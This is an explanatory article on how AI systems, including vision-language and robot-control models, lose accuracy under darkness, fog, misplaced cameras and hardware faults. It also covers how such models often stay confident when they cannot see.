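# Robustness of AI Systems to Degraded Sensors and Unpredictable Hardware

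## What varies between deployments, and what it means to degrade gracefully

Robustness is a computer system's ability to keep giving acceptable service in conditions its developers did not plan for. For an artificial intelligence (AI) system, those conditions include the light reaching a camera, the temperature of the phone running the model and faults in the chip doing the arithmetic. Developers mostly train and test with working sensors on computers they know, but their customers use the product at night, in fog, on an old handset or behind a cracked lens. Research on AI robustness borrows much of its vocabulary from two older engineering fields, dependable computing and computer security.

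Some loss of performance is unavoidable, since software cannot recover detail that a sensor never recorded. Failing to detect the loss is a separate problem that can often be avoided. If a delivery robot detects that its camera has fogged, it can slow down or stop instead of continuing at full speed and risking a collision.

General-purpose systems operate in the widest range of conditions. A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text. A vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction, such as "put the cup in the sink", into robot movements. A language-model agent is a language model that repeatedly issues a command to a software tool, reads the result and chooses the next step. Its "sensors" are mostly files, web pages and output from other programs.

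### What can vary

Sensor data can be degraded or missing. Degraded input arrives but carries less information than usual, as a dark or blurred photograph does. Missing input does not arrive, because the sensor is absent, broken or disconnected. Missing input is usually easier to catch, because a program can check whether a frame has arrived in the last half second. A foggy image has the right size, format and timestamp, and only its contents are poor. The distinction is not always clear in practice, since a faulty camera may keep sending its last good frame, and software that only counts frames will not detect the fault. Many systems also combine several modalities, or kinds of input, such as camera images, sound, text or LiDAR, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. These systems may lose one modality while the others keep working.

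Computing power varies even when every sensor works. A phone slows its processor to cool down, a shared server splits its time among customers, and a device that relies on a distant data centre loses its connection in a tunnel. In February 2017 an engineer at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing arm, entered a wrong command during maintenance and shut down servers across one region. The textbook chapter *Robust AI* recounts that the voice assistant Alexa stopped responding during the four-hour outage, although the microphones in people's homes were unaffected.

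A shortage of computing power first causes delays. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes content failures, where the information is wrong, from timing failures, where it arrives too early or too late. An overheated phone, for example, may compute the same answer two seconds later. That delay is a nuisance in a photo search, but in a braking decision it can be as bad as a wrong answer.

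The hardware can also change the answer. Two healthy chips may round numbers differently or add them in a different order, and engineers often store a model's numbers with fewer bits (quantization) to fit it on a cheaper device. *Robust AI* sorts hardware faults into transient ones, which cosmic rays or electrical interference can cause, permanent ones, and intermittent ones that come and go. It puts transient faults at about a thousand times as common as permanent ones. Some faulty chips produce silent data corruption, a wrong result that raises no error signal.

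### From fault to failure

Avižienis and colleagues define a failure as the moment when the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is an incorrect part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of an error. A fault can lie dormant for years until an input or condition activates it.

*Robust AI* explains the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander in 1999 as a fault that led to an error and then a failure. The fault was a flaw in how the landing software recognised touchdown. When the landing legs unfolded, their vibration activated the flaw, and the software registered the craft as already on the ground, which was the error. The software then shut off the engines too early, which was the failure, and the craft crashed.

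Large systems link many such chains, because the failure of one component is an external fault for the component that receives its output. In a robot, a smeared lens degrades the image, so the perception model places a cup ten centimetres too far left and the gripper misses it. Engineers can interrupt the chain at any step. Some errors also disappear without intervention, when a later value overwrites the wrong one or when nothing ever uses it. A tracking program that reads thirty frames a second may lose one with no effect on its output.

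Whether a system warns the user of a failure depends on a detector. Avižienis and colleagues call a failure signalled if the system detects the loss and issues a warning, and unsignalled otherwise. The detector can also raise a false alarm or miss a real loss. *Robust AI* points out that conventional software tends to crash or show an error message, while a perception model that mistakes a truck for sky returns its answer in the normal format. For example, NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, found in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) that in the crashes it reviewed, Tesla's driver-assistance system did not detect poor visibility, or did not alert the driver, until immediately before impact.

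Learned models complicate the idea of "correct service". Avižienis and colleagues allow for specification faults, in which a product does what its specification requires but the specification is wrong. Nobody can fully specify what a pedestrian looks like, so the training images stand in for a specification, and if they contain no fog, the omission is like a gap in that specification. Machine-learning researchers call the resulting mismatch between the training data and the data a model receives in use "distribution shift". It occurs, for example, when a detector trained on daytime streets is used at night.

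A model can behave well under such a shift by staying calibrated and by abstaining when necessary. A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. If it labels a hundred photographs with 80 percent confidence, about eighty of the labels are right. Abstention means declining to answer or act because the evidence is too weak, as when a number-plate reader returns "unreadable" instead of a guess. Abstention often relies on calibration. Suppose a developer tests a model in daylight and sets it to abstain whenever its confidence falls below 70 percent. If the model still reports 80 percent confidence at night but is right only half the time, it never abstains.

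### Three performance curves

Picture a graph with damage along the bottom, whether failed servers or thickening fog, and performance up the side.

A fault-tolerant system maintains the same level of performance until too many faults accumulate. It has spare parts or repeats its calculations, so single faults do not reach the user. *Distributed Computing From First Principles* (2025) gives the example of services that need a quorum, a minimum number of working machines, to operate. With five machines and a majority rule, such a service survives two losses and halts at the third. Constant performance also hides how close the system is to failing. As Avižienis and colleagues warn, masking faults can conceal a steady loss of spares, so practical designs add error detection.

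*A resilience glossary shaped by context* (2023) follows the safety researcher David Woods in describing brittleness as sudden collapse once disruptions push a system past a threshold. When a system degrades gracefully, its performance falls gradually as parts fail or weaken, to a level that is known and still safe. For example, a video call drops to a lower resolution when bandwidth shrinks.

Engineers have a respectable reason to build brittle systems, which is that they often do better on ordinary days. In 1999 Bush, Hershey and Vosburgh, in *Brittle System Analysis*, borrowed terms from the study of materials to describe the trade. Hardness, H, is the level of performance while conditions stay within the limits the designer allowed for. Ductility, D, is the level of performance outside those limits, and brittleness is the ratio of H to D. In slightly simplified notation, the value of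 a design to its user is

Utility = P(in) × H × U(in) + P(out) × D × U(out)

where P(in) and P(out) are the probabilities that conditions fall inside or outside the limits, and the two U terms weigh how much performance matters to the user in each case.

In an invented example, a brittle design scores 100 within the limits and 10 outside them, a ductile design scores 90 and 70, and both U terms are 1. The brittle design comes out ahead when conditions stay within the limits more than about 86 percent of the time. If performance outside the limits matters twice as much, perhaps because that is when people get hurt, the threshold rises to about 92 percent. A developer who tests only in good conditions has in effect set P(in) to 100 percent, and will choose the brittle design.

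The position of a brittle component also matters. When Bush and colleagues simulated two components in series, they got the best performance with the more brittle one at the end, where its collapse disrupts fewer other components. The model was very simple, so the result is only suggestive. Still, a robot that depends on a camera has its perception model near the start of the chain, where a mistake affects every later component.

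Degradation is graceful only if the reduced level of performance is known, which takes measurement, and safe, which takes planning. A gradual decline is not enough. For example, a car whose detection range shrinks smoothly in fog still becomes more dangerous if it holds motorway speed. *HiLO* (2026) lists what matters at the search engine Bing when demand exceeds computing capacity: whether basic functions survive, how relevant the results remain, how much capacity the cutback frees, and stability, which is the percentage of pairs of repeated queries that return identical responses under identical conditions. Stability is easy to overlook, and it has a counterpart outside search, since a robot that keeps switching between full and reduced speed may be harder to work beside than one that stays slow.

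*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026), a proposal for controlling AI computing facilities, sets out in advance what the controller should do when a reading is degraded or missing. For a quantity that changes slowly, the controller uses a forecast with a wider margin of uncertainty. For a quantity critical to safety, it assumes a conservative bound. Where no safe substitute exists, it suspends optimisation.

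### When a check cannot run

A system cannot always degrade gradually, because some decisions have only two outcomes. If the camera in a face-recognition lock fails, the front door must still be either locked or unlocked. A fail-open door unlocks, which could let a stranger in, while a fail-closed door stays locked and keeps the owner out. Neither setting suits every door, because people escaping a fire need the door to open, but a pharmacy's drug store must stay locked.

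The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes much the same trade-off in different terms. A *fail safe* system stops in a way that prevents damage to data, property or life, though the failure may still compromise security. A *fail secure* system preserves its secure state, though the failure may still cause damage. In ordinary speech "safe" covers both, so a designer who promises that a product "fails safely" has not said whether it puts preventing damage or preserving security first. NIST also defines *fail soft*, the selective shutdown of affected, non-essential functions, which comes close to graceful degradation.

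A weaker check can make the choice less stark. For example, the door might ask for a PIN when the camera fails. *Verifying Graceful Degradation in a Distributed Malware-Detection System with SPIN* (2026) describes a longer chain of fallbacks. A computer sends the features of a suspicious program to a main server; if no verdict arrives before a deadline, it tries an older server; if that also times out, it scans the program locally against a smaller database. The local scan always returns a verdict, so users can keep working, but it may miss malware that the servers would catch. This tradeoff is sensible when servers go down by accident, but an attacker who can overload both servers can force the computer to use the weaker local scan.

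### Accidents and attackers

Reliability and security need separate treatment. Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, contrasts software that must survive random errors with software that must survive an intelligent adversary who tries to make it fail in the worst way at the worst time. Dividing a program into modules can keep accidental errors from spreading, but LibreTexts' *Introduction to Secure Systems* cautions that this assumes nobody is causing the errors on purpose.

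Assuming that sensors fail independently can greatly understate the risk of losing them all at once. Suppose a front door has two cameras, and each is dark for one hour in a thousand. If they fail independently, both will be dark together for about one hour in a million, or one hour every 114 years. But a burglar could tape over both lenses on any night.

Accidents are only roughly random, because one cause can affect several components at once, as when fog dims both cameras. *Robust AI* quotes a 2015 directive from the US aviation regulator about the Boeing 787, which had four main generator control units. If all four started up together and ran continuously for 248 days, a software flaw would put them all into failsafe mode at the same moment, and the aircraft would lose all its AC power. Failures with similar underlying errors, which Avižienis and colleagues call common-mode failures,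 defeat redundancy even without an attacker.

The two fields also share a vocabulary. In the taxonomy of Avižienis and colleagues, an attack is a malicious external fault, and one of their examples is a person who heats a memory chip with a hairdryer to cause errors that let software break security rules. But engineers need different evidence for attacks than for accidents. A failure rate from a year of ordinary use is a fair guide to next year's accidents but a poor guide to an attacker who has studied the product and can wait.

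The goals can also conflict. Ross Anderson's chapter *What Is Security Engineering?* gives the conventional view that software engineering ensures that certain things happen and security ensures that certain things don't, but adds that reality is much more complex. The door has to let the owner in and keep strangers out, using the same camera in the dark.

Four questions apply to any sensor, processor or chip that may weaken or fail. How much performance does the system lose? Does it detect the loss? Does it then carry on, slow down, hand over to a person or stop? And how much computing power does protection require, and how many legitimate users does the system turn away because of it?

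## How poor light, fog and misplaced cameras reduce accuracy

Darkness and fog remove information before any software runs, which puts a physical limit on how accurate any model can be. A bumped camera mostly keeps the information and only changes where it appears in the picture. Current models also make mistakes on pictures that still contain everything needed for the right answer.

### Too few photons

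A camera pixel measures light by counting photons, the smallest units of light. Photons arrive at random, like raindrops on a paving stone, so a pixel that collects N photons on average will vary from one exposure to the next by about the square root of N. Engineers call this variation shot noise. The camera's electronics add a further error, the read noise r, which is the same in bright and dark scenes. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) divides the signal by the two errors combined:

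SNR = N / √(N + r²)

In a sensor with a read noise of 5 electrons, a well-lit pixel that detects 10,000 photons has a signal-to-noise ratio of about 100, so the random error is about 1 percent of the signal. The ratio falls to 8.9 at 100 photons and to 1.7 at 10 photons, where the error is more than half the signal.

As light fades, edges disappear before overall brightness does. Suppose a grey cup reflects 10 percent less light than the table behind it. If a pixel collects 10,000 photons from the table, the difference is 1,000 photons, ten times the noise. At 100 photons the difference is 10, slightly less than the noise of 11. At 10 photons the difference is 1 and the noise is about 6. Averaging a patch of 100 pixels in software cuts the noise tenfold and may reveal the cup, but it blurs away anything smaller than the patch, such as the print on a label.

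A longer exposure collects more light but blurs anything that moves during the exposure. Sixteen times the exposure raises the 10-photon pixel's signal-to-noise ratio from 1.7 to about 12. A phone on a tripod can stay still that long, but a moving robot arm often cannot, so in a dark room the robot's software may receive images with motion blur as well as noise.

### Fog and lost contrast

Fog blocks part of the light coming from an object and adds a glow of its own. The meteorologist Harald Koschmieder described both effects in the 1920s:

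I = J × t + B × (1 − t), with t = exp(−3.912 × z / V)

I is the brightness the camera records, J is the object's brightness in clear air, B is the brightness of the fog, t is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera, and z is the distance to the object. V is the visibility, the distance at which only 2 percent of the contrast remains, which is where the number 3.912 comes from.

Two surfaces at the same distance have the same t, so fog multiplies the difference between them by t. An ordinary 8-bit image has 256 grey levels, and the largest possible difference, black against white, is 255 levels. For an object 20 metres away:

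| Visibility | Share of light getting through (t) | Black against white | Two greys 50 levels apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 0.457 | 117 levels | 23 levels |
| 20 m | 0.020 | 5 levels | 1 level |
| 10 m | 0.0004 | 0.1 levels | 0.02 levels |

Below a visibility of about 14 metres, even black against white differs by less than one grey level at this distance, and rounding can give both surfaces the same pixel value. A dark coat against a grey wall reaches that point at about 20 metres. (The table assumes that pixel values are proportional to light. Most cameras apply a curve, which shifts the exact thresholds.)

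Finer grey levels would not recover the image, because the noise from the fog is much larger than the signal. Suppose a white surface would send 10,000 photons to a pixel in clear air. At 10 metres' visibility, only 4 of them get through, while the glow of equally bright fog adds about 10,000 photons with a noise of 100. Software can remove the fog by inverting the formula if it has an estimate of the distance, but this requires dividing by t, the fraction of light that gets through. The division multiplies the noise by about 2 at a visibility of 100 metres, by 50 at 20 metres and by 2,500 at 10 metres.

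The data processing inequality, a result from information theory, states that processing an image cannot increase the information it holds about the scene, so no model, however large, can recover a difference that noise or rounding has erased. In *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, Turgeman and Tirer (2025) prove that, when sorting images into two classes, the best possible classifier for processed images makes at least as many errors as the best possible classifier for the originals.

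A model can still guess from context. A tall dark shape in a kitchen is probably a fridge, and a model that has learned from thousands of kitchens will often be right. But the guess is based on other kitchens, so it is least reliable for whatever is unusual in this one, such as a person standing where the fridge normally is.

### What vision-language models lose

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 openly available vision-language models on 49 kinds of image alteration. Of these, 42 had three strengths and the other seven, such as flipping the image, were either on or off, which makes 133 settings. The main results are averages across nine of the models. The figures here come from 869 questions in MMBench, a multiple-choice test about pictures.

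How bad an image looked to a person did not reliably predict how much accuracy fell. Strong darkening reduced accuracy by 1.6 percentage points on average, while mild glass blur, which distorts the picture slightly as textured glass does, reduced it by 8.1 points. Upsampling, which enlarges an image by filling in values between the original pixels, reduced it by up to 34 points at the strongest setting. Saxena and colleagues suspect that this is because of how these models cut an image into small square patches. Darkening leaves the pattern inside each patch intact, but blurring and upsampling disturb it.

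Turning the picture upside down lowered accuracy by 10.3 points, although it removes no information. Part of the drop comes from questions about which object is above another, because the flip changes their correct answers. The rest is a weakness of the models that better training might fix, unlike the loss in thick fog.

Mild glass blur also did more harm than strong glass blur, so a developer cannot test a model only on the strongest degradation and assume that it will handle milder ones.

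Accuracy alone can hide how much a model has stopped using the picture, because many questions are easy to guess from the text. Saxena and colleagues measure this with two quantities:

Visual gain = accuracy with the clean image − accuracy with no image

Relative corruption error = (accuracy lost to the alteration / visual gain) × 100%

Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, answers 90.2 percent of the MMBench questions correctly with the images and 42.0 percent without them, a visual gain of 48.2 points. Strong upsampling lowers its score by 30.2 points. Divided by the visual gain, that loss gives a relative corruption error of 63 percent. At an error of 100 percent the image no longer helps, and above that the model would do better without it.

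On MMMU-Pro, a test of professional-level knowledge, images raise accuracy by only 11.9 points on average, so a small drop in accuracy can mean that most of that benefit is lost. A model can evidently keep answering without an image, and accuracy scores don't measure whether its confidence falls too.

### Why digital darkening is too easy

The loss of 1.6 points is weak evidence of how accuracy would change in real darkness, because the benchmark darkens an image by multiplying every pixel value by 0.1. This shrinks any noise already in the image by the same factor, so apart from rounding, the signal-to-noise ratio is the same as in daylight.

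A real camera would do much worse in light dim enough to cut pixel values to a tenth. Pixel values aren't proportional to light, and under the usual approximation a tenth of the pixel value corresponds to about 1/158 of the light. A pixel that collected 10,000 photons would then collect 63, and its signal-to-noise ratio would fall from 100 to 6.7. Saxena and colleagues test shot noise only on images of normal brightness, where the strongest setting lowered scores by 5 to 13 points, depending on the model family. The benchmark's fog is similarly limited because it has a single opacity setting, whereas real fog hides distant objects first.

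Park, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *DarkQA*, tried to reproduce real low light. Their test has about 9,400 questions on views of 52 indoor scenes, such as whether the picture contains a cushion or which object is closest. The researchers darken each view to five levels, from a quarter of the original light to 1/512, and make two versions at each level. One version is only darker. For the other, they estimate the raw sensor data from the image, add shot noise, read noise, faint banding across rows and rounding errors, and then process the result as a camera would.

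Every model tested became less accurate as the images degraded. Testing on dark images with and without noise lets a developer tell whether a model fails because of darkness or noise, which call for different remedies. Even the noise-free images lose information at the darkest level, because rounding leaves only about 16 of the 256 grey levels in use.

### Robots in changed light and behind obstructions

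A robot acts on what its cameras record, and each mistake changes what they record next. Three recent benchmarks measure how changes to camera images affect vision-language-action models. All three alter LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves household objects. Simulation lets researchers repeat a task with only one thing changed, but none of the results below comes from a physical robot.

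In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed the colour and direction of the lights, the shadows and the highlights on objects. The success rate of OpenVLA, an early open model, fell from 76.5 to 4.4 percent, while that of its successor, OpenVLA-OFT, fell only from 97.1 to 85.8 percent. Much of the difference comes from OpenVLA-OFT's second camera, which is on the robot's wrist and views objects from close up. A version of OpenVLA-OFT trained without the wrist camera lost 27 percentage points under the same lighting changes, instead of 11.

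*LIBERO-Plus* counts blur, fog and glass distortion as sensor noise but does not include photon noise. These distortions lowered OpenVLA-OFT's score by 20 points and OpenVLA's by 57. The lighting tests change the character of the light more than its brightness, so neither set of tests shows how these robots would perform in a nearly dark room.

*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the effects of 22 disturbances on seven models. Success rates fell from 79 to 97 percent without disturbances to between 40 and 63 percent on average with them. Covering 10 to 40 percent of the image lowered success rates the most, to 33 percent of their undisturbed level.

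The effect of blur differed widely between models. Averaged over three strengths of motion blur, the worst model kept 2 percent of its success rate on clean images and the best kept 69 percent. OpenVLA-OFT kept 61 percent under mild motion blur, 29 percent under medium blur and 2 percent under strong blur. π0.5 kept 77 percent under changes in brightness but 34 percent under motion blur. These results suggest that a robot working in dim light should use short exposures and accept some noise, though none of these studies compared short, noisy exposures with longer, blurred ones at a fixed light level.

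The absolute figures in *LIBERO-MOR* call for some caution. The success rate of one model, TBD-VLA, fell by about a third at the mildest motion blur and hardly any further at the strongest. A drop with this pattern may come partly from the test set-up, so the comparisons between disturbances are more informative than the sizes of the drops.

### Misplaced cameras and miscalibrated arms

A robot's equipment also changes over its working life, when someone knocks a camera or remounts the arm on another table. In *LIBERO-RIG*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed only this equipment and kept the tasks the same. They varied 11 of its properties at five strengths each and ran nine models for 881,500 episodes in total.

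Without changes, the models succeeded in 84 to 98 percent of episodes. The eight models tested on every group of tasks had a pooled success rate of 93 percent. That rate fell to 91 percent when the changes were mildest, 77 percent at the middle strength and 51 percent at the highest.

Of the medium-strength changes, moving the main camera reduced success the most. Shifting it 20 degrees around the workspace and 20 percent closer or farther away cut the success rate to 45 percent. Rotating it 10 degrees in place cut the rate to 60 percent.

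In most of these failures the objects were still in view. Cui and colleagues checked every altered camera position and found that an object needed for the task was out of sight in only about 5 percent of the episodes with changed cameras. In one set of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT fell to 23 percent even though every such object remained visible, because the model had learned to act from one viewpoint.

Other faults leave the camera image unchanged. If the stored angle between the camera and the robot arm is wrong, every movement goes in a slightly wrong direction. Rotating the commands by 10 degrees reduced the success rate to 75 percent, and a 25-degree rotation reduced it to 28 percent.

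Timing faults can be worse. When the control loop ran at 5 commands a second instead of 20, success fell to 15 percent. At the normal rate, the arm completes only about 17 percent of each commanded movement before the next command arrives, so models learn to output commands for large movements. At the slow rate, the arm completes about 64 percent, so it overshoots.

Training on varied images does nothing for such faults. OFT-Plus is a version of OpenVLA-OFT that received further training on the altered scenes of *LIBERO-Plus*. Cui and colleagues compared the two, averaging over all five strengths:

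| Change | OpenVLA-OFT success | OFT-Plus success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.6% | 97.0% |
| Main camera moved | 59.0% | 78.7% |
| Main camera turned | 70.1% | 86.7% |
| Wrist camera shifted | 73.0% | 72.3% |
| Commands rotated (calibration) | 67.3% | 66.3% |
| Control rate changed (timing) | 66.1% | 65.3% |

The extra training varied the main camera but not the wrist camera, and it helped only with the main camera. A developer who tested only changes to the main camera would wrongly conclude that OFT-Plus was robust in general.

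The design of the controls affected how well models handled rotated commands. X-VLA, which outputs the position the robot's hand should reach instead of the next small movement, kept a 97 percent success rate under rotated commands, presumably because it can correct the remaining error at each step. When the main camera moved, its success rate was 30 percent, among the worst of the models.

*LIBERO-RIG* and *LIBERO-MOR* found different effects from errors in the robot's reading of where its hand is. In *LIBERO-RIG*, errors of middle strength left pooled success unchanged, but in *LIBERO-MOR*, models kept only 39 percent of their clean success. *LIBERO-MOR* used larger errors in the hand's angle, up to 15 degrees against 8, but that alone may not explain the gap, because OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 were tested in both. Developers should repeat the test on the actual robot before relying on either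 result.

### More light and more varied training

The most reliable way to improve images taken in the dark is to provide more light with a lamp or collect more with a larger lens. In the earlier example of a pixel with 10 photons, a perfect sensor with no read noise would raise the signal-to-noise ratio from 1.7 to 3.2. Collecting four times the light with the ordinary sensor would raise it to 5.0, because shot noise limits even a perfect sensor and more light raises that limit. In fog, reducing the distance to the object helps most. At a visibility of 20 metres, an object keeps 38 percent of its contrast when viewed from 5 metres away and 2 percent from 20 metres.

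Training on varied data works well when degraded images still contain the information the robot needs. Fei and colleagues generated more than 20,000 successful robot runs with altered cameras, lighting, backgrounds, objects, instructions and image quality, and trained OpenVLA-OFT further on them. On their own benchmark, the success rate rose from 55.6 to 92.8 percent with changed cameras and from 78.6 to 89.3 percent with blur and fog. The training and test scenes came from the same generator with different settings, so these gains are probably near the upper end of what to expect elsewhere.

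Training a model on varied camera positions can worsen its performance on other tasks. In a pilot study, Cui and colleagues trained OpenVLA-OFT on randomly placed cameras. The model got better at short tasks with moved cameras, but its success rate on long tasks under normal conditions fell to 69 percent. Training on a second mixture of data brought that rate back up to 85 percent but lost most of the improvement with moved cameras. Neither version performed better overall than the original model.

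### Enhancing the image first

Software that brightens and cleans a dark image before a model receives it can improve accuracy, even though it cannot add information. The data processing inequality rules out such a gain only for the best possible classifier, and real classifiers have learned from limited data. Turgeman and Tirer prove for a simplified two-class problem that some preprocessing step reduces the estimated error for any finite number of training examples. Enhancement can also help a model trained only on daylight images because it makes a dark image more like them.

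The evidence suggests that enhancing dark images improves recognition when the enhancer and the recogniser suit each other. *A review of advancements in low-light image enhancement using deep learning* (2025) compares accuracy before and after enhancement across published studies and finds that recent methods improve several vision tasks overall. In *Towards Realistic Low-Light Image Enhancement via ISP Driven Data Modeling* (2025), the researchers enhanced 7,363 dark photographs and retrained an object detector on the results. The best enhancer had learned from simulated noise in raw sensor data, which supports using realistic noise in testing too.

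*Recognition-Oriented Low-Light Image Enhancement based on Global and Pixelwise Optimization* (2025) trains an image enhancer to raise a recogniser's accuracy without changing the recogniser.

Putting a ready-made enhancer in front of a general-purpose model gives weaker results. Park and colleagues tried four enhancers with their vision-language models. The enhancers improved accuracy inconsistently, at some levels of darkness, and never restored it to its level in good light. *AMIEOD* (2026) attributes a similar problem in object detection to the remaining difference between enhanced images and the well-lit images detectors are trained on. Its system chooses an enhancement method for each image.

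Making an image look better to people does not always help a model classify it. *Dirty Pixels* (2017) shows noisy, blurred photographs that a standard classifier still got wrong after conventional cleaning. A system trained to clean and classify images together got them right, although its processed images kept more noise and scored poorly on the usual measures of image quality.

Enhancement can also invent detail. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 1.7, many scenes could have produced the same dark pixels, and a learned enhancer outputs one that resembles its training images. On a number plate, it may turn a smudge into a crisp 8 when the digit was a 3. The studies above count correct answers whether the enhancer recovered the details or guessed them, so they cannot show how often it invents something.

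Enhancing an image is riskiest when a single detail decides the outcome, as in reading a license plate or a medicine label. A system for these tasks should keep the original frame alongside the enhanced one and run any check for darkness on the original, because an enhanced frame can look well lit even when the camera collected little light.

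## Why models stay confident when they cannot see

A vision-language model takes a question and an image as input. Darkness, fog or a failed upload destroys evidence in the image but leaves the question intact, and the model can often produce a fluent, plausible answer from the question alone. If someone sends a black frame and asks what is in the mug, the model may well answer "coffee". That reply looks like one based on a clear photograph, so a person or program that reads only the reply cannot tell the difference.

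### How training rewards guessing

During training, a model receives an image, a question and the correct answer, and the training software adjusts the model to make that answer more probable. The penalty on each example, called the cross-entropy loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct answer. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, prove that this penalty barely separates a model that uses images from one that ignores them when the questions give away their answers. Between the best possible model of each kind, the difference in average loss is

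I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

H(A | Q) is the uncertainty about the answer A when the model has only the question Q. H(A | Q, V) is the uncertainty that remains when it also has the image V. The difference is the information the image adds.

Suppose 90 percent of the bananas in the training photographs are yellow and 10 percent are green. A model that ignores the photographs and always gives "yellow" a probability of 90 percent has an average loss of 0.47 bits, compared with zero for a model that reads the colour perfectly. Now suppose the model must identify the number on a football shirt, and 100 numbers are equally common. A model that ignores the photographs and gives each number a probability of 1 percent has an average loss of 6.6 bits, so the training penalty for ignoring the image is about 14 times as large for shirts as for bananas.

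Ordinary training data also has no examples with missing or mismatched images, so training never rewards the model for declining to answer. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the model behaves as if the most likely image for the question were present. This is a hypothesis, but one of their experiments supports the wider argument. After they further trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model, on ordinary pairs of questions and images, its accuracy on valid images rose from 49 to 56 percent. But on black or unrelated images, the share of replies that treated the image as real evidence rose from 45 to 96 percent.

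In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) propose that a model that cannot see an image sometimes answers from the text alone and sometimes forms a false internal image and answers from that. They trained simple classifiers on the intermediate numbers inside two open models. The classifiers could often identify replies that closely matched what the same model wrote without the image. The signal was strongest on radiology questions, which fits the idea of a false image because their text contains few clues. If the proposal is right, removing giveaway wording from training questions would prevent only the answers that come from the text alone. However, the evidence is a correlation, and the labels came from a rough measure of text similarity.

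### Accuracy and confidence in fog

In *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, Fauzan and Surya (2026) measured how far confidence lags behind the drop in accuracy as fog thickens. They took 1,000 everyday photographs, estimated the distance to every pixel and added fog with Koschmieder's formula. Visibility started at 250 metres and halved at each step down to 1.95 metres. They drew a red box on top of the fog to mark one object, and the models chose the object's name from four options, so random guessing would get 25 percent right.

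The five models were open and small, with 2 to 5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Fauzan and Surya recorded the models' answers and three signals of doubt. Internal confidence is the probability the model gives to the option it chooses, which software can read directly from an open model. Stated confidence is the number the model writes when the prompt asks how sure it is. To measure abstention, they repeated the question with an extra option, "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide", and counted how often the model picked it. In another run, they offered "I don't know" instead.

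The results for Qwen3-VL-2B show the pattern:

| Visibility | Accuracy | Internal confidence | Stated confidence | Chose "too unclear" | Chose "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear image | 99% | 100% | 95% | 1% | 0% |
| 62.5 m | 97% | 99% | 95% | 8% | 1% |
| 15.6 m | 74% | 91% | 93% | 44% | 19% |
| 7.8 m | 38% | 82% | 90% | 85% | 53% |
| 3.9 m | 25% | 80% | 90% | 94% | 66% |
| 1.95 m | 25% | 81% | 90% | 93% | 64% |

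The five models had each lost half of their advantage over guessing by the time visibility fell to between 12 and 16 metres, close to the typical scene distance of about 14 metres. At 1.95 metres they did no better than on a plain grey image, yet four of them still averaged 68 to 84 percent internal confidence and 61 to 100 percent stated confidence. The internal confidence of the fifth, SmolVLM2, fell with its accuracy, but was too low even on clear images, where it was 70 percent and the model was right 85 percent of the time.

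Fauzan and Surya express the lag as a blind-spot width:

W = log10(V_acc / V_aware)

V_acc is the visibility at which accuracy has fallen halfway from its clear-image value to chance. V_aware is the visibility at which a signal of doubt has moved halfway, with confidence falling towards chance or abstention rising towards 100 percent. W is zero when accuracy and the signal reach their halfway points at the same visibility, and positive when the signal reaches its own only in thicker fog.

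For Qwen3-VL-2B, V_acc is 12.4 metres. A drop in its internal confidence to 62.5 percent, halfway between 100 and 25, would count as a reaction, but its confidence never fell below 80 percent. V_aware, if it exists, is therefore below 1.95 metres, and W is at least log10(12.4 / 1.95) = 0.80. After the model has lost half its accuracy, visibility can shrink by another factor of six without a matching drop in confidence. For the other three confident models, the lower bounds on W range from 0.79 to 0.86.

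Abstention worked much better. Qwen3-VL-2B chose the "too unclear" option on half the questions at a visibility of about 14 metres, slightly before it had lost half its accuracy (W = −0.06). When the option was "I don't know", it abstained on half the questions only at about 8 metres (W = 0.18). The wording mattered less for InternVL3.5-2B, and for the larger Qwen3-VL-4B and Gemma-4-E2B, abstention rose about as fast as accuracy fell with either option. SmolVLM2 chose "too unclear" on 96 percent of the clear images, which makes the option useless for that model. Developers therefore have to test the wording on the model they use.

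Rewording the request for a confidence score did not help. When Fauzan and Surya told Qwen3-VL-2B to give a low number if the image was too unclear, its average stated confidence in the thickest fog rose from 90 to 96 percent.

Fauzan and Surya also asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether the object in the box was a dog. In thick fog, the confident models answered "No" almost every time. They rarely used the option to abstain, choosing it for no more than 10 percent of questions at 7.8 metres. Because "No" was the correct answer to half the questions, their accuracy settled at 50 percent, even though they missed the named object nearly every time it was there. If a robot asked such a model "Is there a person in the way?" in thick fog, the answer would probably be "No" even if someone was there.

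These models are far smaller than the strongest ones. The fog is synthetic, perfectly even and does not blur the picture, and the distances used to generate it are estimates. If all the distances are wrong by the same factor, the visibilities in metres change but W does not. A second set of images, with the colours of clear ocean water instead of fog, showed the same pattern. The standard five-level fog test would not have revealed this pattern, because its levels correspond to a visibility of roughly 55 to 110 metres, where these models lose little accuracy.

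### Stated and internal confidence

Confidence scores can still be useful when their average is high, if wrong answers get lower scores than right ones. Researchers measure this with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

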